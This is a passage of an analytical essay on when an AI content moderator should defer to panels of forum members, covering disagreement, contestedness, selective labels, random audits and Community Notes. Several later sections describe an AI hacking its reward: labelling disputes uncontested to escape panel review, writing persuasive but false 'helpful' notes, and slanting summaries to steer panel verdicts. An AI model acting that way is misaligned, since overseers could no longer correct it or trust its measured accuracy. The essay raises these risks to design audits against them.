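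However, detailed rules can make raters agree without making their labels useful. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how researchers defined violence on television so precisely that their raters agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights. Kraus and Kroll recommend removing disagreement from tasks such as counting words, where it means someone made a mistake, and preserving it where people have to rely on their own beliefs and experience.

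Researchers can separate slips from real differences, but it takes extra work. For one of the data sets in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels. They then judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid, which added 7,732 judgements. A forum could similarly take a sample of posts and show panelists the reasons on both sides after the vote. A panelist who says "I missed that line" made a slip, but one who understands the other side's reasons and still votes the same way probably has different values.

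### The nearest thing to a binding procedure

In all these experiments, people's answers were used as labels or reference grades, not as binding decisions. The closest work on a real procedure is *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024), which examines divided votes among judges of the European Court of Human Rights. It traces their disagreements to law that supports more than one outcome, unclear or conflicting evidence, complicated facts, and social or political controversies for which judges may find no precise legal explanation. A better-informed model might predict some of these splits, but the judges' votes still decide the case.

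No published experiment seems to have used predicted disagreement to choose which cases go to a real binding procedure. Yadav's moderation test compared rules for handing over comments, but used the share of raters who called a comment toxic in place of a verdict. A court's past cases would allow a more direct test, because the court has already decided all of them. Researchers could have a model predict each outcome, then hand over either the fifth of cases where it expects the judges to be most divided or the fifth where it is least sure of the outcome. They could then compare how often the model contradicts the court on the remaining cases under each rule.

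## Should a contested matter go to the procedure even when its verdict is predictable?

Contestedness is how much the people affected dispute how to settle a matter or who should settle it, whether or not anyone holds a vote. It differs from vote disagreement and mismatch risk, which both concern how a vote would go. People can dispute a matter bitterly even when everyone knows how a vote would end.

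Suppose the forum is about country life, and a member posts a photograph of a deer he has shot. Of the 1,001 members, 85% would vote to remove hunting photographs and 15% to keep them. A panel of 11 would remove the photograph about 99.7% of the time, so an AI that removes it has a mismatch risk of about 0.003, far below the convening cost of 0.2. Vote disagreement is about 0.26, well below the 0.47 at which a panel of 11 becomes worth convening. But 60 members have signed a protest. They want hunting photographs to stay and object to software deciding the question before any member has heard their case.

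If the forum uses mismatch risk to decide whether to convene, the AI removes the photograph itself, which saves the members time and gives most of them the result they want. If the forum convenes whenever a matter is disputed, 11 members hear the hunters' case and almost certainly remove the photograph anyway, but the hunters keep their standing as people whose views the forum has to hear before it overrules them.

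### Why disagreement might call for a vote

The best-known argument for giving dispute this importance comes from Jeremy Waldron, who calls the conditions that make political authority necessary the "circumstances of politics". *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* summarises them as a felt need for a common decision in the face of disagreement. Both conditions are needed, because people who agreed would have nothing to settle, and people who didn't need a common decision could each act on their own opinion.

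The same article argues that the need to act together is more fundamental than the disagreement that discussions of Waldron usually emphasise. So before counting objections, the forum would ask whether it needs a single decision at all. If each member could choose whether to see hunting photographs, the hunters and their critics could both have what they want. A filter wouldn't help with whether to ban a member, because that decision has to be the same for everyone. The forum would also need a single decision if the photographs appeared on a shared front page.

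That need alone doesn't justify a vote, because a single ruler or the AI could also make a common decision for everyone. Waldron's case for voting rests on a further claim, which Eisgruber quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement* (2002). Waldron argues that majority decision not only helps people act together but also respects them, by giving each person's view equal weight in choosing the group's view.

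Waldron (2006) applies the argument to courts that strike down legislation. He begins with a 2003 Massachusetts ruling that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated constitutional rights. Many people welcomed the ruling, but he asks whether judges should have the power to settle such questions when citizens disagree about what rights people have. He separates outcome-related reasons, which concern how good a procedure's decisions are likely to be, from process-related reasons, which concern who is entitled to take part. Acting on an accurate forecast of the panel's verdict can produce the same outcome without letting anyone take part in the decision.

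A panel vote with a nearly certain result gives each panelist little influence. With 85% of members on one side, a panelist's vote decides the result only if the other ten split 5–5, which happens about 0.8% of the time. But the panelists still have what Waldron calls "equal potential decisiveness", while nobody has any influence when the AI acts on a forecast. The random draw is a bigger problem, because about half of all panels would include none of the 60 members who signed the protest, and about one in six would include nobody who wants to keep the photograph. A quick ballot among 11 strangers would do little for the hunters. To respect them in Waldron's sense, the panel should at least read their case before it votes.

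### The case against a predictable vote

The obvious objection is that hearing predictable cases wastes panels. If members post 50 hunting photographs a year and a panel hears each one, the convening costs total 10, but only about 0.14 contradictions are prevented. Those panels could have heard harder cases. On a post that splits members 60/40, a panel prevents a mismatch risk of 0.25, about 90 times as much as on a hunting photograph.

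The argument from contestedness has to justify convening the panel even when the objectors are going to lose. The hunters might persuade the panel, as is often pointed out, and that is a good reason to hold a hearing, but it is already part of mismatch risk. If hunters who present their case win one time in three, the AI's forecast of 99.7% was wrong, and the ordinary deferral rule would convene the panel.

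The case for convening a panel is more convincing if one hearing can settle many cases. The forum could convene a panel on one photograph, publish the hunters' argument and the vote, and let the AI apply the verdict to the other 49 until someone raises a new argument. The convening cost would fall from 10 to 0.2 per photograph, which seems reasonable for a dispute that matters to 150 members. The forum's rules would have to let one panel's verdict cover similar posts, and members would need a way to show that their post was different.

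Another objection is that some contested claims are mistaken. Sasahara and colleagues point out that whether two drugs interact has a ground truth, whereas the fairness of a policy typically doesn't. If 60 members insisted that two drugs are safe to take together, the forum should consult a pharmacist instead of holding a vote. The members might still legitimately object to who decides, for example if the moderators' chosen expert works for the manufacturer, in which case the forum should consult a different expert.

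Saying that one side is mistaken about a question of value doesn't help much, because each side says this about the other. Waldron's argument requires only that people disagree about such questions and need to act together anyway, so it applies even if the questions have right answers. Estlund, in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, describes the result as an "unusual and inspiring faith" in democratic legislation, and notes that it counts against supreme courts as well as would-be dictators.

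### Four institutions that wait for an objection

Several institutions already use dispute to decide which cases reach a fuller procedure. They differ in who can object, how hard it is to object, and what happens if nobody does.

| | Who objects | What it costs | What it achieves | If nobody objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | a party to the case | a $300 fee and 40 copies of a petition, normally within 90 days | the justices may take the case | the lower court's judgment stands |
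| Wikipedia's proposed deletion | any editor | one edit within seven days | the page can't be deleted without a further step | the page disappears |
| Swiss optional referendum | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | a signature campaign of up to 100 days | a national vote | the law takes effect |
| Oversight Board | a user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals, or Meta itself | time and, for users, some privacy | the Board may take the case | Meta's decision stands |

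The *Rules of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026) waive the fee for people who can't afford it and let them file fewer copies. Under Rule 10, nobody has a right to be heard. The justices look for "compelling reasons", such as a conflict between two federal appeals courts on the same important matter. They rarely take a case because a lower court may have got the facts wrong or misapplied a correctly stated rule. This is nearly the opposite of the standard deferral rule, which hands over cases where an error is likely.

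Waldron's two conditions help explain the difference. When two appeals courts read a federal law differently, people in different states live under different versions of it, and the country needs a common reading. A complaint from the losing side is less informative, since practically every petitioner thinks the lower court was wrong. But the justices can overlook ordinary errors partly because lower appeals courts have usually had a chance to correct them. A forum with a single panel has no lower panel to correct errors first, so Rule 10 isn't a good reason for it to ignore mismatch risk.

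Wikipedia uses both forecasts and objections to decide which deletions need a discussion. Under its criteria for speedy deletion, administrators can delete a page without discussion if it has no practical chance of surviving one, but only in the kinds of case that editors have agreed on, such as vandalism. For other pages whose deletion seems uncontroversial, an editor can propose deletion by adding a notice, in effect predicting that nobody will object. Everyone else then has seven days to object by removing the notice. If someone does, anyone who still wants the page deleted has to open a discussion.

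The results of these discussions are fairly predictable. Between 2005 and 2018, when the first vote was for deletion, the proposal succeeded 84.5% of the time. An AI could act on that first vote alone under the forum's 20% threshold, because its mismatch risk would be 15.5%. Wikipedia's editors normally continue the discussion for a week but can end it early if an overwhelming consensus develops.

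In Switzerland, the objectors need far more support, but once they have it, parliament can't refuse a vote. According to the Swiss Parliamentary Services' *Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), parliament passed 936 acts open to this kind of challenge during the four legislative terms from 2007 to 2023. Opponents forced votes on 52 of them, and voters rejected 18. The news site Swissinfo reports a similar pattern between 1874 and 2021, when voters rejected 84 of 200 challenged measures.

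So an objection can also be evidence of mismatch risk. Swiss voters contradicted parliament on 35% of the acts that reached a vote in those four legislatures, and a 35% risk would be enough to convene the forum's panel even if the existence of a dispute didn't matter in itself. The figures don't show what voters thought of the other 884 acts, some of which may have been unpopular even though nobody organised a campaign against them.

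High reversal rates can also have other causes. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between social media users and platforms. By the end of August 2025 it had made more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of them against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). But its *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many cases in which the user wins by default because the platform doesn't supply the disputed content. A default doesn't show that the reviewers disagreed with the platform's decision, since the platform didn't give them what they needed to review it.

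The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, uses objections only to find cases it might hear. Facebook's *Oversight Board to Start Hearing Cases* (2020) commits the company to enforcing the Board's decisions on individual posts. Users and the company soon submitted more than 20,000 cases, from which the Oversight Board (2020) chose six. Under its *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024), the Board looks for cases that set precedents, matter to public debate and affect many people. It therefore resembles the forum that holds one hearing on hunting photographs and applies the result to the rest.

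What stays in effect during a dispute may also influence the result. A Swiss law normally stays out of force until the vote. The Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, says that this helps opponents, because voters are more willing to reject a law they haven't yet seen applied (reproduced in International IDEA's *Legal provisions for optional referendums at national level*). The parliamentary figures fit this claim, since voters rejected 18 of 48 acts not yet in force but none of the four already in force. Four is a very small number, though, and these were urgent laws, which may have been popular for other reasons. The forum would still have to decide whether the photograph stays up while the panel considers it.

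### Should the AI wait for someone to object?

An AI could instead predict which posts people would object to and convene the panel before anyone asks. This could help people who don't know a decision affects them. Suppose the photograph's caption reveals the location of a farm whose owner doesn't use the forum. She might object strongly to the post staying up, but she will never see it.

Prediction could also help people who are afraid to object. The Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn users that appeals aren't anonymous and that the Board may receive details such as their name, location, age or gender. A woman whose post about a violent relative was removed may reasonably decide not to appeal, even if the removal was a serious matter for her.

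But people can choose whether and when to object. A member can decide that a removal isn't worth a fight, wait until she has allies, or drop her protest in return for a clearer rule. If the AI convenes a panel because it predicts that she would object, it makes that choice for her and may start a public argument she wanted to avoid. In Switzerland, even filling in the name on a petition must now be the voter's own act. Officials no longer accept signatures when a relative has filled in the signer's name, as used to happen in some households, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland cracks down on fake referendum signatures*.

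Predictions also produce false alarms. Suppose 20 of the forum's 1,000 daily posts would draw an objection. An AI that finds 16 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 114 posts, 98 of them undisputed. Panels for all 114 would cost 22.8. Notifying the people the AI expects to object, and convening a panel only if they do, would cost much less. The forum could let a designated member object for people who can't, such as the farm's owner.

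Predicted objections would then add to expressed ones without replacing them. If 60 people protest after the AI predicted that nobody would mind, their protest should still count. Nobody seems to have tested how well predicted objections match actual ones, so the forum has no evidence to justify ignoring a real protest in favour of a forecast.

### False disputes and missing ones

If an objection can force a vote, people have a reason to manufacture objections. Swiss campaigns often pay companies to collect signatures. Swissinfo's *Measures against Swiss ‘signatures scam’ appear to have an effect* describes criminal charges over 21,000 allegedly forged signatures on popular initiatives, which are petitions to change the constitution. An official said there was no reliable evidence that forgeries had brought any petition to a vote. Bluewin's *Fedpol conducts searches in connection with suspected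 electoral fraud* (2026) reports that investigators searched several signature-collection companies in January 2026.

Paid signature collection can also keep real objections from being counted. According to a criminal complaint described by Swissinfo, some companies gathered signatures that nobody had ordered and then pressed campaign committees to buy them. If a committee refused, the signatures could go unused, even though the people who signed thought they had registered an objection.

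On the forum, a threshold of ten signatures would let one person with ten fake accounts force a panel. Fifty such petitions would add a loss of 10, the same as ten decisions that contradict the panel. A threshold of 50 signatures would make this harder, but a group of 40 members could then never get a hearing without outside support, however strongly they felt. The forum could keep the threshold low by checking accounts and limiting how many petitions each member can sign in a year. The US Supreme Court can make a party pay damages for a frivolous petition, but a similar penalty on the forum might discourage people with good complaints more than it discourages a company that treats it as a business expense.

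Low thresholds don't help people who aren't allowed to object. Until 1971, Swiss women couldn't vote in federal elections or sign petitions for a referendum, so they couldn't help force a vote even on a law that angered most of them. People who are entitled to object may also be scattered, frightened or unaware of one another. The Oversight Board reduces this problem by making hate speech against marginalised groups one of its priorities, so a case can come to its attention for reasons other than the number of complaints. On the forum, a few members might get a hearing if they show that a decision affects them much more than it affects others.

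The hardest case is an injustice that nobody disputes. Suppose the forum has always removed accusations of harassment against long-standing members as "personal drama", and even the people harassed have come to accept this. The AI can predict the panel's verdict, members would vote almost alike, and nobody objects, so mismatch risk, vote disagreement and contestedness are all low, which suggests that the AI should keep removing the accusations.

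A regular review could at least bring such a practice to someone's attention. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public spaces, recommends a deliberative body that meets every quarter whether or not anyone has complained. Clusters of complaints, high-impact projects, policy changes and drift in the system would trigger extra meetings. The forum's panels could similarly review one long-standing practice every few months. They might still uphold the removal of harassment complaints, since the panelists come from the same membership that accepts it. Outside advice or testimony from people who have left the forum might help, but no rule for convening a panel can ensure that its members recognise an injustice.

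### Who decides what counts as contested?

An AI that labels posts as contested or uncontested also decides how much power it has. In the hunting case, convening the panel adds a loss of 0.2, while acting alone has an expected loss of 0.003. A system trained only to reduce that loss does better by about 0.197 each time it labels such a post uncontested, so training favors that label even if the system doesn't seek power. Its own decisions can also make the label look correct. If it removes every hunting photograph within seconds, few members will see one and object to its removal, so there will be little record of anyone caring.

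A legislature can have similar control over its own limits. The Swiss constitution requires parliament to put important rules into laws, which voters can challenge, but lets it put less important ones into ordinances, which they can't. The constitution lists some important subjects, such as political rights and taxes, and parliament decides the remaining cases. Parliament can also declare a law urgent, and voters can't challenge an urgent law that lasts a year or less. But an urgent law needs the support of a majority of all members in each chamber and must have an end date.

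Sasahara and colleagues argued in September 2026 that this kind of sorting shouldn't be left to an AI alone. They were discussing systems that combine several AI advisers' answers into one. Such a system might handle millions of queries, and if it treats a contested issue as settled, it can hide legitimate disagreement from its users. They conclude that deciding which questions are suitable for combined answers "is itself a governance decision". They spend only a few sentences on this near the end of a paper about the jury theorem and don't develop it. The Swiss rules suggest a fuller reason, which is that whoever sorts the cases also decides how far the check on their own decisions extends.

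The Supreme Court and the Oversight Board both choose their own cases, and the Court describes the reasons listed in Rule 10 as "neither controlling nor fully measuring" its discretion. These are poor precedents for letting the AI choose which disputes go to a panel, because the AI keeps the decision for itself when it declines to convene one, whereas the justices leave a case they refuse with another court. The forum could therefore let a group of members choose which disputes the panel hears, while giving the AI no power to reject them.

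The AI would still have to sort 1,000 posts a day, because people can't read them all first. The members could authorise it to decide certain kinds of post alone, much as Wikipedia's editors do for speedy deletion. In August 2025 those editors added pages made up mainly of low-quality AI-generated text to the kinds that qualify. On the forum, the AI would assign each post to a category and notify the people affected when it had decided alone, and a valid objection would then send the post to the panel. The AI could also refer posts to the panel itself, but it couldn't cancel a member's request for the panel to decide.

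Someone still has to decide what makes an objection valid, and members may disagree about that too. The 60 hunters would probably prefer a threshold of ten signatures, while members who are tired of the subject might prefer 100. The whole membership should vote on the threshold, as it should on the authority cost, even if the AI can predict the result. A simple majority could still set the threshold too high for the hunters ever to get a hearing. To prevent this, the forum could require a two-thirds vote to raise the threshold, or guarantee every group of a certain size at least one hearing a year.

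## How can the match with the procedure be learned and checked when verdicts are seen only after deferral?

When a member objects to a removal and the panel restores the post, the forum learns that the AI contradicted the panel. But most of the AI's decisions draw no objection, so no panel reviews them. Suppose again that the AI decides 800 of a day's 1,000 posts alone, forecasting a 90% chance that a panel would agree with each decision, and sends the other 200 to panels. If its forecasts are accurate, panels would have disagreed with about 80 of the 800 decisions. If it is overconfident and the right figure is 70%, they would have disagreed with about 240. The forum's records would look the same either way, with 200 verdicts on the harder posts and none on the rest.

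This is the selective labels problem, which also affects the online shop's declined purchases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses it in bail decisions. Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, but the forum can convene a panel on any post, including one the AI is sure about.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because the court knows whether they failed to appear. A model selects the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The method then compares how many of the defendants released by the model and by the stricter judge failed to appear. The forum could do something similar if the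 AI convened a panel in March for every post with a forecast below 95%. Those verdicts would show how an 80% threshold would have performed on posts between 80% and 95%, but the forum would have no verdicts for posts above 95%.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to estimate a single error rate from selective labels. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether a label is missing is unrelated to what the label would have been. The second is that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. The first assumption holds for panels the forum's AI convenes, because the AI uses only recorded features, but it fails for posts that reach a panel because a member knew something the AI didn't. The second fails completely, because a post with a forecast above the threshold has no chance of reaching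 a panel unless someone objects.

### Asking the panel in order to learn

*Online Decision Mediation*, by Jarrett and colleagues, deals with a system that has to learn under these conditions. In the paper's main example, a trainee doctor makes a diagnosis and the system has three options. It can accept the diagnosis, intervene with its own, or request a senior doctor's opinion. It learns the senior doctor's answer only if it makes a request. With a for the trainee's decision, h(x) for the system's, V for the expert's, k for the cost of intervening and c for the cost of a request, the expected loss on one case is

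- accept: P(a ≠ V)
- intervene: P(h(x) ≠ V) + k
- request: c

Suppose volunteer moderators make the first decision on the forum, and overruling one adds a loss of 0.1. A moderator removes a post that the AI thinks 85% of panels would keep. The expected loss is 0.85 for accepting the removal, 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25 for restoring the post, and 0.2 for convening a panel, so the AI convenes one. If the forecast were 95%, the AI would restore the post, because the expected loss of doing so would fall to 0.15. Without a moderator's decision to accept or overrule, the choice reduces to Chow's rule with verdicts as labels.

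Jarrett and colleagues treat the expert's action as the ground truth. This is a strong assumption when the expert is a senior doctor, but it is true by definition when the expert is a panel whose verdict determines the correct answer.

Always choosing the option with the lowest expected loss is best if the model is already perfect. But an imperfect model that is slightly too confident will not request the expert's answer, so its error will go uncorrected and it may repeat the mistake indefinitely. Jarrett and colleagues' algorithm, UMPIRE, avoids this by reducing the penalty for a request according to how much the answer could improve the model. It compares several versions of the model that all fit the past data. If their predictions for a case differ, the expert's answer will help to show which versions are right.

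For example, suppose two equally plausible versions of the forum's AI give a post a 99% and a 71% chance of being kept. The average is 85%, so keeping the post carries a mismatch risk of 0.15. This is less than the panel's cost of 0.2, so the ordinary rule keeps the post without a panel. Because the versions disagree, UMPIRE's formula discounts that cost by about a third, to about 0.13. The mismatch risk is now higher than the cost, so the AI convenes the panel. If both versions had given 85%, the cost would have stayed at 0.2 and the AI would have kept the post without a panel. The members may be divided over that post, but the AI wouldn't learn much from one more verdict.

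Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six data sets, with simulated trainees who were wrong about half the time, and it accumulated less avoidable loss than every alternative on each. The most informative comparison is with a method that made as many requests but chose the extra ones at random. Over 2,000 patients in an Alzheimer's study, UMPIRE accepted 90 wrong diagnoses from the trainee, compared with 128 for the random method. UMPIRE's advantage shrank as the expert became less predictable, because randomness in the answers is hard to distinguish from gaps in the model's knowledge. UMPIRE may therefore help the forum less with posts that divide the members.

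*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) adds the problem of a queue. Reviews take time, so each post sent to reviewers delays the others, and its label arrives late. The algorithm sends a post for review if a wrong automatic decision would probably do more harm than the delay. It also sends some posts mainly for their labels, when it is still unclear whether keeping or removing posts of that type is better. Those posts go to the front of the queue, but only one at a time, so that they don't use up the reviewers' time.

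### Random audits

The posts the AI learns most from are a poor sample for measuring its error rate, because the AI chose them for being unusual. The forum needs audits to measure it, which means sending the panel randomly chosen posts that the AI would otherwise have decided alone. Random choice gives every post a known chance of a verdict, so it satisfies both assumptions that the AI's own choices violate.

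Suppose the forum audits 300 randomly chosen removals of obvious spam and the panels agree with every one. If the mismatch risk is p, the probability of no contradictions is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the forum can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 1%. With three contradictions, the upper bound would be about 2.6%.

The 300 audits cost 60 at a convening cost of 0.2 each, less any contradictions they prevent. If the forum audits 2% of the 800 posts that the AI decides alone each day, it will reach 300 in about 19 days.

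On closer posts, even perfectly calibrated forecasts leave some contradictions. If the forum audits 300 posts with a forecast of 90%, about 30 contradictions would match the forecasts, while 90 would mean that the AI was badly overconfident and should have convened a panel for all 300 posts.

It makes sense to audit delicate posts more often than spam, but then the forum can't simply count contradictions. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each contradiction by the chance that the post had of being audited. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 posts alone in a fortnight:

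| | Posts decided alone | Chance of audit | Audits | Contradictions found | Each one stands for | Estimated contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine posts | 8,000 | 1% | 80 | 2 | 100 posts | 200 |
| Delicate posts | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 30 | 10 posts | 300 |

The panels contradicted the AI in 32 of 280 audits, or 11%. The weighted estimate is 500 of 10,000, or 5%. The weighting works because a post with a 1% chance of an audit counts 100 times if the forum audits it and not at all otherwise, which averages out to once. But rare audits make the estimate unstable, since one more contradiction among the routine posts would raise it from 5% to 6%.

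Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside a fixed part of reviewers' time for labelling, since this can waste capacity when many posts need review. That is a good reason not to train the AI mainly on random audits, but it matters less for checking the AI, because a sample chosen by the AI can't replace a random one. The forum could lower the audit rate on busy days, as long as it records the rate that applied to each post.

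The members should also control the random draw. The AI should record its decision on a post before it learns whether that post will be audited, or it could be more careful on only the audited posts. The panel shouldn't know what the AI decided, since panelists may follow it.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An audit measures how well a threshold works after the AI has used it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. They use language models to judge which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. A user sets a target, such as 85% agreement with the human majority, and the system declines to judge when it isn't confident enough. It works as follows:

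1. Collect a random sample of cases with human labels. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
2. Estimate the model's confidence on each case. In the full version, the model sees examples of one annotator's past choices and predicts that person's answer. It repeats this for several annotators, and its confidence is the average probability of the most likely answer.
3. Start with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. Among the cases above it, count how often the model disagrees with the human label.
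4. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that will hold in at least 90% of samples.
5. Lower the threshold step by step while the bound stays at or below 15%, and keep the last threshold that passes.

Suppose 200 forum posts are above a threshold of 0.9, and the AI contradicts the panel on 20 of them. The observed rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 13%, so the threshold is acceptable. At a threshold of 0.8, there are 300 posts and 39 contradictions. The observed rate of 13% would be acceptable, but the upper bound of about 16% is too high, so the forum keeps the threshold at 0.9.

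Jung and colleagues tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They used three models, passing a case to a stronger one when a weaker one wasn't confident enough. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the system decided 63.2% of cases on average and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, agreed with people only about 78% of the time when it judged every case. When the threshold was chosen from the observed rate, without the upper bound, the two models that decided a substantial share of cases met the target in only 54% to 57% of runs.

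This data set had only one human label per case, so the run tested agreement with one person, not a majority. A second test, on summaries of online posts, used several labels per case. With a target of 90%, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs.

To test whether the system declined the cases that divide people, Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human judgements on each case in a set from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority on cases the system decided, and 81.5% on cases it declined. Even if everyone chose at random, the average majority among three to five people would be about 69% to 75%, so the difference is larger than it looks. The system's confidence therefore partly reflects human disagreement, although it had no model trained specifically to predict disagreement.

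To use this method, the forum would have to convene 500 panels on randomly chosen posts, at a cost of 100. It couldn't use its existing verdicts instead, because they come mostly from posts on which the AI was unsure. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) avoids the separate sample by learning the threshold during use. Its algorithm sorts cases by the model's confidence and tracks how often the model is right at each level. Until there is enough evidence, the algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably compatible with the answers so far, so it keeps asking the expert.

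For a forum that plans to decide 50,000 posts and has no queue, the formula requires 60 verdicts in a row that match the AI before it may act alone at that level of confidence. If the AI matches 90% of verdicts, it needs about 360 panels. Relying on the observed match rate without this caution would require fewer panels at first, but a few lucky matches could make the AI stop asking, and it then couldn't discover its mistake. Like UMPIRE, the algorithm assumes that the expert's answer is always correct.

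Both methods control averages, which can hide contradictions concentrated in one group. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 posts alone, and 500 of them are in a dialect that it often misreads. It contradicts the panel on half of those and on 2% of the rest. Overall it contradicts 4.4% of verdicts, below a 15% limit, although its decisions on the dialect are no better than chance. A random sample of 300 audits would include only about 15 posts in the dialect. The forum could instead audit one in five of the dialect posts, which would give about 100 verdicts, and report the group's mismatch risk separately. Someone has to think of checking the group first, so there is reason to let members suggest groups.

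### When the members change

The guarantees also assume that future cases resemble earlier ones. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by setting the threshold on answers from one set of chatbots and using it on answers from others. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it decided slightly fewer cases. However, the human preferences it predicted stayed the same throughout the test.

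Suppose 90% of panels would have kept political satire last year, but after a bitter election only 40% would. The AI still keeps all 500 satirical posts each month, though panels would have removed about 300 of them. Without audits, nobody sees those verdicts. A 2% audit rate would send about ten of the posts to panels, and about six of those panels would vote for removal. If the old forecast were still right, six or more removals out of ten would happen about once in 7,000 months, so the forum could notice the change within a month. With only 50 satirical posts a month, the forum would get about one verdict a month and might need most of a year to notice.

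Mou and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with their system, which tracks experts who tire during the day. The system observes an expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it can't detect when the expert recovers. They suggest deferring occasionally just to get feedback. In their image experiments, removing all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points when the expert followed the pattern from training. When one simulated expert's accuracy suddenly dropped in a way that was new to the system, feedback raised accuracy by up to 0.58 points. These gains are small, but the correct labels never changed in those experiments. On the forum, a change in the members' opinions changes the labels, so missing it could be much more harmful.

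The AI can also cause the change. If a year of removals drives hunters off the forum, later panels will be more likely to vote against hunting photographs, and the audits will show better agreement. The audits will be accurate, but they won't show whether the AI learned the members' opinion or helped to form it. The forum could leave a few randomly chosen topics entirely to panels for several months and compare how opinion develops there and elsewhere. This test would be weak if the same people read every topic, but it would still keep some verdicts free of the AI's direct influence.

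### Notes written by AI and rated by people

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, already lets AI and a collective procedure work together on a large scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if enough people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the formula, which predicts each rating as

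overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Only the note's own score counts towards publication. If a note's good ratings come from one political side, the last term accounts for most of them and the note's score stays low.

Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes, but only people's ratings decide which ones X shows. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter et al., 2026) describes the largest of these programs, which the paper's own team at SpaceXAI built. In June 2026, the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the ratings. On 30% of the posts with a helpful note, only people had proposed notes.

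The program predicts verdicts so that it uses fewer ratings. One model skips posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes a proposed note if early ratings suggest it will fail. A note needs about ten ratings to be rated helpful, but it can be deleted after as few as three. Each deletion prevents the verdict that would have shown whether the prediction was right. The program also shows a model its recent failures so that the model can reject similar drafts. These failures include deleted notes, so a note deleted because of a wrong prediction can be used as an example of failure when the model judges later drafts.

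Human writers provide a partial check, because they can write notes on posts that the program skips. The largest list of candidate posts included 73.4% of the posts for which people wrote a helpful note. The program's filter reduced this to 55.8%, discarding about a quarter of the listed posts that had a helpful human note. This comparison reveals some mistakes that the program's own notes couldn't, though the sample isn't random because people choose what to write about.

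The verdict also depends on when a note reaches the raters. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all gave the AI's notes better ratings on average, but only 13% of the AI's notes were officially rated helpful, compared with 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings, and the formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human notes. An AI trained only on the official outcomes could therefore learn to treat a well-written note as a bad one because it came late.

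X also tried having an AI revise its notes in response to ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The revisions generally made the notes more helpful, but they still reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. The AI often adopted factual corrections but rarely adopted suggestions about policy. So even when people can comment on every draft, the AI may leave out some of the judgements that only people can make.

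The more serious risk is that an AI trained to get good ratings learns to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are false, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking." X's rules strengthen the incentive to please raters, because a program whose net success rate rises from 10% to 20% can submit 500 notes a day instead of 50. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it was published before AI writers joined. Ratings can't show whether notes are still that accurate, because false notes that fool raters also get good ratings. Someone would have to investigate the claims in a random sample of published notes.

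The forum's AI has less opportunity to steer verdicts towards its predictions if it only keeps or removes posts, because the panel judges the members' writing. But if the AI also summarises posts for the panel, it could learn to write summaries that lead to the verdicts it predicted. Its measured mismatch risk would then fall even though it knew no more about what members want. The forum could test for this by showing some randomly chosen panels only the original post and comparing their verdicts with those of panels that read the summary.
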